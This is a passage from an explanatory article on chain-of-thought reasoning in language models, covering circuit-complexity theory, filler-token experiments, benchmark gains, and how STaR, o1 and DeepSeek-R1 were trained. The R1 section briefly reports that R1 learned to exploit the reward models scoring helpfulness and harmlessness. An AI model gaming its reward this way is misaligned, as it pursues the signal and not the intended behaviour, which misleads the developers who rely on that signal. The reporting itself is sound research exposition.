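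The 2026 proposal is also about training methods, whereas his July 2023 post mainly defended publishing test results. A lab could follow both by reporting what its models can do and withholding how it trained them. That separation would hardly have been possible with chain-of-thought prompting in 2020. To report GPT-3's best score on word problems credibly, a researcher would have had to explain that the model wrote out its steps first, and any reader with access to GPT-3 could then have used the technique.

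## Why written steps help, and on which tasks, 2023 to 2024

Both sides of the 2023 dispute accepted that written steps make a model more capable, but nobody had a well-tested explanation of why. Over the next two years, theorists worked out which problems a model can solve with and without written steps. Other researchers looked for an explanation in the training data or measured which tasks benefit.

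### Operations in a row

A transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, one layer at a time. In each layer, the calculation at each token can use the previous layer's results for that token and the ones before it. Results pass only to later layers, so if layer 40 finds that 23 − 20 is 3, layer 41 can use the 3, but layers 1 to 40 cannot. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can follow one another.

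Once the model has written it down, the 3 enters the next pass at the bottom, with all the layers ahead of it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. For GPT-3, with its 96 layers, fifty tokens of working make room for about 4,800 more layers of computation in sequence. (Safety researchers later argued from the same limit that models must write down their reasoning on hard enough problems.)

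### What the theorems prove

To make this precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. An AND gate gives yes if all its inputs are yes, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

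TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), uses a definition in which a gate may have any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

Circuits of fixed depth can still do a lot. One MAJORITY gate can compute the result of an election with a thousand voters, and a few layers of gates can add up a thousand numbers. The problems that seem to lie outside TC0, such as checking whether a series of one-way streets connects two addresses, involve following a long chain of dependent steps.

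Earlier work had shown that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, and Li and colleagues found that what written steps add depends on how the number of steps grows with input length.

| Growth in written steps | Example for 1,000 tokens | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
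|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 | Only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without MAJORITY gates |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Only problems in L, which a computer can solve with very little memory | Still only problems in AC0 |
| Linear | 1,000 | All problems that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others | All problems that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time | All problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve |

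A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or open. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

Ten steps add so little because a shallow circuit can check every possible version of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. If each step writes one of two symbols, ten steps can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different texts, while 1,000 steps can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far too many to check this way. In their list of current results, Kolaitis and Sengupta tighten the entry for Merrill and Sabharwal in the logarithmic row from L to TC0.

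The proofs for longer chains are constructive. In the one by Li and colleagues, each pass of the model looks up the earlier outputs that the next gate needs and writes that gate's output as one token, so a circuit with T gates takes T tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal do much the same with the steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer.

These results depend on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the numbers inside the model increase slowly with the length of the text. Their constructions also need an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which one token draws on others) and a slightly modified way of rescaling numbers between layers. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, which is more realistic, but allow a different model for each input length. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, so it is only a widely believed conjecture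 that a model that answers immediately can't solve every problem in P. With fixed precision the gap is proven, because AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

### Rearranging five objects

The standard example of a problem that seems to need written steps is combining rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects. Take these three:

- A = (2, 1, 4, 5, 3)
- B = (3, 5, 1, 2, 4)
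- C = (5, 1, 2, 3, 4)

We combine A with B by reading B from left to right and using each number as a position in A. B starts with 3, and the third number in A is 4. The next number in B is 5, and the fifth number in A is 3. The remaining numbers, 1, 2 and 4, give 2, 1 and 5, so the result is (4, 3, 2, 1, 5). Using C to look up positions in this result gives (5, 4, 3, 2, 1). Someone who has written down (4, 3, 2, 1, 5) can forget A and B, and each further permutation takes only one more round of lookups.

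Adding a list of numbers is easier to do all at once than combining permutations, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. Combining B with A, instead of A with B, gives a different result, (5, 3, 2, 4, 1). Order also matters for permutations of fewer objects, but for up to four objects there are known shortcuts that work at a fixed depth. If a standard conjecture is right, no such shortcut exists for five.

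Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on this task. Without written steps, most got about 20% right, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out the partial results solved the task well. To test whether the partial results helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict them without ever receiving them back as input. These models did not solve the task. On another task, repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after a division, a single layer was enough once the model could write steps.

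The theorems apply to inputs of unlimited length, so they explain less about everyday questions than they might seem to. A thousand permutations can be combined in about ten rounds by combining neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of the results, and so on, so GPT-3's 96 layers could in principle be enough. The cafeteria apples problem needs only one subtraction and one addition, so a shortage of layers can't easily explain why a large model got it wrong.

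A theorem about expressive power proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training on ordinary text will find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating such results to real trained models "a central challenge" for the field. A model may have enough layers to perform two operations in a row without having learned to do so. Explaining the apples example therefore requires looking at what models learn from their training data.

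### Facts that seldom appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that written steps help when each training text covers a small group of related things and these groups overlap. They give the example of a question about the climate in France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages about a country describe the climate of its capital. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can then use the connection between Paris and its climate, which appears many times in its training texts.

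Suppose, with invented numbers, that some texts mention rain in the hills and the level of a river, and others mention the river and whether a ferry runs, but none mentions both the rain and the ferry. After rain, the river is high 90% of the time. The ferry is cancelled on 80% of days when the river is high and 10% of other days. If rain affects the ferry only through the river, the chance of a cancellation after rain is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. A model that has to link the rain to the ferry directly has no examples to go on, so it will probably fall back on the ferry's overall cancellation rate, which is 24% if the river is high one day in five.

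Prystawski and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another. Each training sample covered only a neighbourhood of closely connected variables, and certain pairs never appeared in the same sample. The models then had to predict one variable in such a pair from the other.

When the models answered directly, they gave roughly the overall frequency of the variable they were predicting. Their predictions were much more accurate when they first generated values for other variables. The models chose these variables themselves and did about as well as when the researchers chose the ideal ones. Generating values for irrelevant variables did not help. The advantage largely disappeared when the training samples covered almost all the variables at once, or grouped variables that had little to do with each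 other.

Each prediction was an average over ten chains, because single chains varied a lot. Written steps reduced systematic error but added random error, which averaging removed. This may be part of why majority voting works so well with chain of thought.

These worlds are far simpler than language, but language models have shown a similar weakness. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts, including GPT-4o, could combine two of those facts if they wrote out the steps, but not if they answered directly. They sometimes succeeded without written steps when one of the two facts was real. Such models have more than enough layers for two lookups in a row, so the obstacle probably lay in what they had learned.

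More recent models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without written steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Models can therefore learn to combine some facts without writing out the steps, though accuracy still falls quickly with each extra fact.

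### Errors that multiply

Gwern, who chronicled the hobbyists' discovery, gives a simpler statistical account in *NN Inner Monologue*. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 99% per step, this rises to about 95%. Asking for written steps turns one hard task into several easier ones, so it may raise the accuracy of each step. Gwern guesses that getting the same improvement from direct answers might require a model more than ten times larger.

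The multiplication also makes long solutions less likely to be correct, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Whether written steps help therefore depends on how accurate the model's direct answers are. If a model solves 10% of five-step problems directly, written steps raise its accuracy if it gets each step right more than 63% of the time, since 0.63⁵ is about 10%. If it solves 60% directly, it needs to get each step right more than 90% of the time. This fits what Wei's team found in 2022, when written steps gave no benefit or slightly lowered accuracy for small models and on very easy problems. The calculation is simplified,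 and it doesn't explain why a written step should be more reliable than an unwritten one. The limit on depth and the gaps in the training data are both possible reasons.

### Bad logic and rows of dots

All of these accounts hold only if the content of the steps matters. In 2022 researchers found that worked examples with invalid reasoning helped almost as much as valid ones, but critics objected that such studies covered only a few fairly easy tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* extended the test to all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, using worked examples rewritten so that the reasoning was nonsense but the final answers were still right. In one example, the reasoning was that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018.

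On average, the nonsensical examples worked nearly as well as valid ones, and better than examples with only the answers. While preparing them, the researchers found that the standard prompts for at least three of the tasks contained mistakes. One prompt gave the product of −61 and −3 as 123, which is the product of −41 and −3.

The experiment used only one model, Codex, and results varied widely between tasks. It scored only final answers, so it can't show whether the model's own steps were as illogical as the examples. A model that learned during training how to work out dates may need an example only as a signal to start writing out steps. The result is good evidence that worked examples don't teach the model logic, but weak evidence that the logic of the model's own steps doesn't matter.

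A more direct test replaces the model's steps with filler tokens, which are text with no content, such as dots or counting. Wei's team tried dots in 2022 and found that they did not help. In 2023 Sachan, at the nonprofit Redwood Research, reported in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit either.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found a task where dots do help. The model must decide whether any three digit pairs in a list add up to 00, adding each column separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three pairs work because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. A list of 12 pairs contains 220 possible groups of three. A small four-layer transformer failed on long lists when it answered immediately, even with five times as much training,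 but reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer.

Dots help here because the model can do the work in parallel. At each dot, it can add two of the pairs and check whether a third completes the sum. The answer then depends only on whether any dot found a match. Dots can't help with a long chain of dependent steps, because a dot doesn't carry any result back to the bottom layer. Pfau and colleagues point out that even a polynomial number of dots keeps a transformer within TC0.

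Their model learned to use the dots only when its training included written solutions that broke the problem into the same parallel parts. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do when people work through a problem, were not enough. A model can therefore have the expressive power for a task, yet ordinary training may not teach it to use that power.

Pfau and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler on ordinary questions, but did not rule it out for larger ones. Larger models have since learned to use it without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, placed dots or counting between the question and the answer and tested two large models whose weights are public:

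| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a number | 54%, 72% | not given |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Recall a name and pick out a letter | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Filler accounts for part of Greenblatt's results too. According to Brauer and colleagues, counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-fact questions from 18% to the 34% given above. But Qwen 3, a similarly large model, gained nothing from filler on the addition tasks.

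Brauer and colleagues also looked at the models' internal states. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, the first fact could be read from its internal states at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. To test whether the model used this information, they copied the internal states at the dots from one question into another. The copied states made the answer to the question they came from much more likely, and in the task with one fact, the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

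When the model wrote out its steps on the chain of equations, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the computation looked more like a single pass spread over many positions. This fits the theory that dots give a model more room to work in parallel, while written steps let it do more operations in a row.

### Where the gains appear

By 2024 people were using chain of thought for almost everything. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, checked whether this was justified. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, which gave them 1,218 comparisons. The technique added an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking coin flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, the average score rose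 only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" also reports new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, which showed the same pattern. Telling a model to think step by step raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 percentage points on the GSM8K word problems and 41.6 on the MATH competition problems. It made little or no difference on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. Outside mathematics and formal logic, 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairs showed a statistically significant gain, and nearly half of those were on MMLU or a harder version of it.

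These MMLU gains also came mostly from mathematical questions. Sprague and colleagues separated the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU. For the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate. Because this test depends partly on the model's response, users can't always apply it in advance to predict which questions will benefit.

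The team separated planning a solution from carrying it out, to find out which part the written steps help with. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The models first wrote the plan as a short program. They then gave the result immediately, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to software that ran it.

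To get most of the gain, the models usually had to work through a plan in writing as well as have one, and ordinary software worked through the plans better still. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly with keeping track of intermediate results, as both the limit on depth and Gwern's arithmetic would suggest. The findings fit less well with the account based on separated facts, because written steps brought no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require joining several facts. However, nobody checked how often those facts appeared together in the models' training data.

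Sprague and colleagues tested prompted models. Later work on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought by default, found gains on simple factual questions too. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose reasoning users can switch on or off. Reasoning helped the models recall obscure facts even when the question needed no deduction, and it didn't help noticeably more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones.

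Some of the benefit of written reasoning came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. On another set, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. The gain from the repeated text stopped growing after a couple of thousand tokens and never matched the gain from real reasoning.

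The rest came from the content of the reasoning, mostly because it brought up related facts. In *Thinking to recall*, a shorter account of the same work, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) give the example of a model that could name the tenth king of Nepal only after listing the previous nine. Wrong answers were more likely when the reasoning contained a false fact. Selecting, from several attempts at the same question, those whose facts checked out also improved accuracy, which suggests that the link isn't only due to models inventing more when a question is hard.

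Consistent with this, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most about a fifth of those they had not stored. The finding that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and logic therefore holds for prompted models up to 2024, but not for reasoning models in general.

### Imitation of familiar patterns

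Some critics concluded that a model's written steps copy the form of solutions it has seen and involve no reasoning, and that it succeeds only on problems similar to those it has seen solved. The nonsensical worked examples are one piece of evidence. Another is that GPT-4's accuracy falls as problems involve longer chains of dependent operations, a result from another team that Merrill and Sabharwal cite. Examples also help much less when they don't match the task, as Kojima's team found when they put worked commonsense questions before arithmetic problems.

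Each of these findings has another possible explanation. Accuracy would also fall on longer problems if a model followed the right method but made occasional errors, as in the table of multiplied errors. The model that did badly with mismatched examples did far better when it was given no examples and told to think step by step. It could evidently solve the problems, so the mismatched examples probably led it to write the wrong sort of text.

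The experiments with artificial data are better evidence, because the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data. Prystawski and colleagues' models made accurate predictions about pairs of variables that had never appeared together in training. Li and colleagues trained each model on at most 64 million examples, but there are about 25 billion (120⁵) possible sequences of five permutations. A model couldn't have memorised the answers to most of these sequences, so it had learned a step that it could apply to new cases.

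The claim is too strong if "familiar pattern" means a whole solution. It may well be true of single steps, but much of how people solve problems on paper is also combining familiar steps in a new order. The criticism is stronger when applied to how models choose the steps. The models in the artificial experiments had learned one kind of step for one kind of problem, and in the tests by Sprague and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting mostly helped models carry out a plan rather than find one.

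## From a prompt to a trained habit, 2024 to 2026

A prompt can get a model to write out steps, but it does little to improve those steps. Training can improve them by making the steps that lead to right answers more likely. Developers therefore trained their models to write good chains of thought by default, instead of relying on users to ask for them.

### Fine-tuning on self-written solutions

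The Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*) was an early version of this. It repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own solutions that reach the right answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model that had gained nothing from chain-of-thought prompts on arithmetic problems. They used a few worked examples to get the first solutions. In each round, they went back to the original GPT-J and fine-tuned it on the latest correct solutions.

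This loop stalls because the model learns nothing from the questions it keeps getting wrong. For those questions, the team gave the model the right answer as a hint and had it write a solution that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, so that it read as if the model had found the solution unaided.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, direct answer | 20.9% | 3.0% |
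| Prompted, chain of thought | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuned on its own solutions | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| The same, with hints for failed questions | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The prompt had barely changed GPT-J's score on the GSM8K word problems, but the training more than tripled it to 10.7%, which is still poor. On CommonsenseQA, the trained GPT-J scored almost as high as a version of GPT-3 thirty times its size that was trained to answer directly, which scored 73.0%.

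The filter checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five options, so a random guess passes one time in five, even if the reasoning is wrong. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied solutions, more bad reasoning passed the filter and the trained models were worse. The model must also be able to solve some questions before training starts, and GPT-2 could not do this well enough to get started even on addition.

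Zelikman's team pointed out that their loop approximates reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat those with high rewards. Here the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and attempts that earn 0 don't affect training.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck, but it gives few details of the method. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, described o1 as "let's think step by step" applied in both training and use.

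The table compares o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, with each model given one attempt per question. AIME is a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
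| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% |

GPT-4o can also write out its working, so these differences are in addition to what ordinary written steps provide. The gains were largest in mathematics and physics and much smaller in biology, a pattern similar to the one for prompting. MMLU had little room left for improvement. People who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in mathematics and coding, but not in some language tasks.

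### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI did not publish its method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method and released a model with comparable abilities that anyone could download. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first describes an experimental model called R1-Zero. The researchers started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and gave it no worked solutions.

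They did give it a prompt. Every training question came inside a short text explaining that the assistant first thinks through its reasoning and then gives the answer. This is a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt in all but name, and it produced the first chains for the training to improve. Each training step went as follows:

1. The software picks 32 questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, programming and logic.
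2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question.
3. A program rewards each attempt that gets the answer right, by comparing the result with the known answer or by running tests on the code. It gives a separate reward for marking off the reasoning from the answer in the required format.
4. The software compares each attempt's reward with the average for the 16 attempts at that question.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. Limits in the formula stop any single update from changing the model too much.

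The fourth step calculates a number called the advantage for each attempt. This is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the advantage in a few cases, counting only the reward for the answer.

| Right attempts out of 16 | Average reward | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
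| 1 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect, as does a rare failure on an easy one, whereas failures had no effect in Zelikman's method. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about the answer from that question. The newer method therefore still needs questions that the model can sometimes solve.

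R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its average response grew steadily longer, although nothing in the reward favoured length. Late in training the team doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both response length and accuracy jumped, so the old limit had evidently been restricting the model's performance.

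R1-Zero checked its work and tried alternatives more often as training went on. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often, and in one algebra problem it stopped and started again from the beginning. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and present it as a strategy the model developed by itself. But the base model had, as they acknowledge, seen a great deal of mathematical and programming text, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and reinforcement learning may mostly have picked out habits it already showed occasionally.

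Self-checking also had a precursor in prompting. In July 2020, kleptid reported that GPT-3 could run through possible answers and check each one. This fits Holtzman and Tan's claim in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that prompting first unlocked nearly every major ability people attribute to language models. But reliable self-checking seems to have required training.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was poor at writing and general questions. To make the released model, R1, the team went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model again on a broader mixture that included ordinary writing, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

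| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After reinforcement learning | After broader fine-tuning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

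The model trained only to imitate examples of readable reasoning scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME. Guo's team attributes the gap to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. R1 was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and at programming, but slightly worse on the science questions. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made its reasoning easier to read but also slightly reduced accuracy.

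The method depends on answers that a program can check. DeepSeek used other models to assign rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that R1 could learn to exploit those models if trained on their rewards for too long. It therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 steps. This is a reason to expect smaller gains on tasks for which nobody can write a reliable check, such as writing essays.

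### Accuracy and inference compute

A reasoning model's score depends on how much it writes. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on AIME against the computation used to answer, and accuracy rose smoothly when computation was shown on a logarithmic scale. Each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation by the same factor, so later gains took more computation than earlier ones.

One way to use more compute on an answer is to let a single chain run longer. In 2021 Cobbe's team found that a model's solution soon became unrecoverable once it went wrong, but a model that has learned to look for its mistakes can recover. If a model gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its effective accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, which raises its chance of completing a 100-step solution from 37% to 90%. Checking takes extra tokens, which is probably part of why longer chains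 are more accurate.

The other way is to write many chains and choose among them. OpenAI reports these results for o1 on AIME:

| Method | Chains per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 74% |
| Majority vote | 64 | 83% |
| Highest-rated answer, according to a learned scoring function | 1,000 | 93% |

The vote raised the score by nine points but took 64 times the computation. Unlike a vote, a scoring function can pick a right answer that only a few chains reach. The verifier that Cobbe's team trained in 2021 worked the same way.

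Extra attempts help more when something outside the model can check them. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points under the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. Human contestants don't get 10,000 tries, so the second score is a poor measure of how the model compares with people, but it shows that the model could write correct programs and often failed to recognise them.

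More computation helps much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen's team found that much larger token budgets helped considerably on Humanity's Last Exam but hardly at all on a medical benchmark. R1 wrote less on easy problems than on hard ones, but Guo and colleagues still saw it overthink simple questions.

### What is left for the prompt to add

A prompt that asks a model to write out its steps helps less if the model does so anyway. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues reported in 2025 that chain-of-thought prompting still helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to reasoning models. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) summarized the result this way in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, then questioned how such comparisons are made.

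Worked examples can now make models perform worse. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K. Mathstral is specialised for mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong mathematical training, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without it.

| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
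|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Eight worked examples from GSM8K | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Eight examples the model wrote step by step | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |

The 2022 prompt with eight worked examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 11 points. Pushkin and colleagues think that such examples distract a model that already reasons well, because it has to imitate someone else's style and format while solving the problem. The last row supports this, since examples in the model's own style did little or no harm. The step-by-step sentence still added about two points for the two stronger models and 14 for Llama.

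The loss for Qwen2.5 is less certain than the paper suggests. The text gives Qwen's best score with human-written examples as 83.4%, but the results include 87.6% with four examples, only one point below the score with no examples. Formatting can also distort these scores. Given one example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a simple program looked for the answer in GSM8K's usual format, because 96.5% of its replies did not use that format. The same solutions scored 86.9% once the model restated its final answer as a single number.

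These are small models from 2024 tested on one benchmark, and none is an o1-style reasoning model. But Guo's team reports the same effect for R1, which consistently performed worse when the prompt contained examples. They recommend describing the problem without giving examples.

### Requested and forced answers

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is the difference between a model's score when prompted to write out steps and its score when it is supposed to answer directly. The gain will be small if the model writes out steps in both cases, so these small gains don't show that written steps no longer matter much.

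Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the direct answer. The researchers who ran these 16 had asked for the final answer, shown examples that contained only answers, or just posed the question.

They therefore compared two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt tells the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, the evaluator uses the same prompt but also writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cuts the model off after at most 16 more tokens. When asked to divide 10 by 2/3 and give only the final answer, one model gave an 84-token reply that explained how to divide by a fraction. When forced, it answered "10 × 3/2", which was marked wrong.

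The main experiment covered 29 models with public weights and up to 35 billion parameters. Each answered the questions with chain of thought and in both direct conditions, under 24 differently worded prompts. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, a selection of competition problems from MATH, an average of 43% of requested answers were longer than 16 tokens. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Some long answers just restated the question. Another model, used as a judge, detected a real reasoning step in about two thirds of the long answers on the two mathematics tests and in at most 1% of the short ones.

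Models still gave long answers a third of the time when a stricter prompt forbade them to show their working "under any circumstances".

The most accurate model tested was Qwen4-Max, the flagship of the Chinese company Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. On 398 problems from MATH-500, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced answers. It gave long responses to 79% of the requests for answers.

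### Correcting the gain

A short calculation accounts for most of this difference. Let C be the accuracy with chain of thought, F the accuracy of forced answers, and w the share of requested answers that run past 16 tokens. Suppose that long requested answers are right as often as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as often as forced answers. The accuracy of requested answers is then

w × C + (1 − w) × F

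Subtracting this from C gives the gain over requested answers:

(1 − w) × (C − F)

So the gain over requested answers is 1 − w times the gain over forced answers. On a smaller set of MATH-500 problems, Qwen4-Max scored 98.9% with chain of thought and 83.9% with forced answers, and 76% of its requested answers were long. The formula predicts a score of 95.3% for requested answers (0.76 × 98.9 + 0.24 × 83.9), and the measured score was 95.5%. For the 398 problems, it predicts a gain of 3.4 points ((1 − 0.79) × 16.0). The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9.

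The calculation also works in reverse. Given only the 2.7-point gain and the 79% share, one could divide 2.7 by 0.21 and estimate that written steps were worth about 13 points. This estimate becomes useless as the share of long answers approaches 100%, because it divides a tiny gain by a tiny number. A model that always reasons gains nothing from a prompt that tells it to, however much its accuracy depends on the reasoning.

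This can also change which of two models seems to benefit more. The two models below are invented, and their requested scores come from the formula.

| | Forced | Requested | Chain of thought | Long answers | Gain over forced | Gain over requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50 points | 10 points |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 80% | 0% | 30 points | 30 points |

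About one in five pairs of real models changed order on each of the three main benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard). Rewording the whole prompt within one condition reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs. The correction reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 84 to 24, out of 406, on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

The correction assumes that long answers get the full benefit of chain of thought, which is only roughly true. On MATH-500, the 29 models got 38.0% of the questions right when they answered at length without being prompted to reason. On the same questions, they scored 17.7% when forced to answer without reasoning and 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, so unprompted reasoning provided only about 70% of the full benefit. The correction failed altogether on HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia passages, because many answers there are long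 names rather than reasoning.

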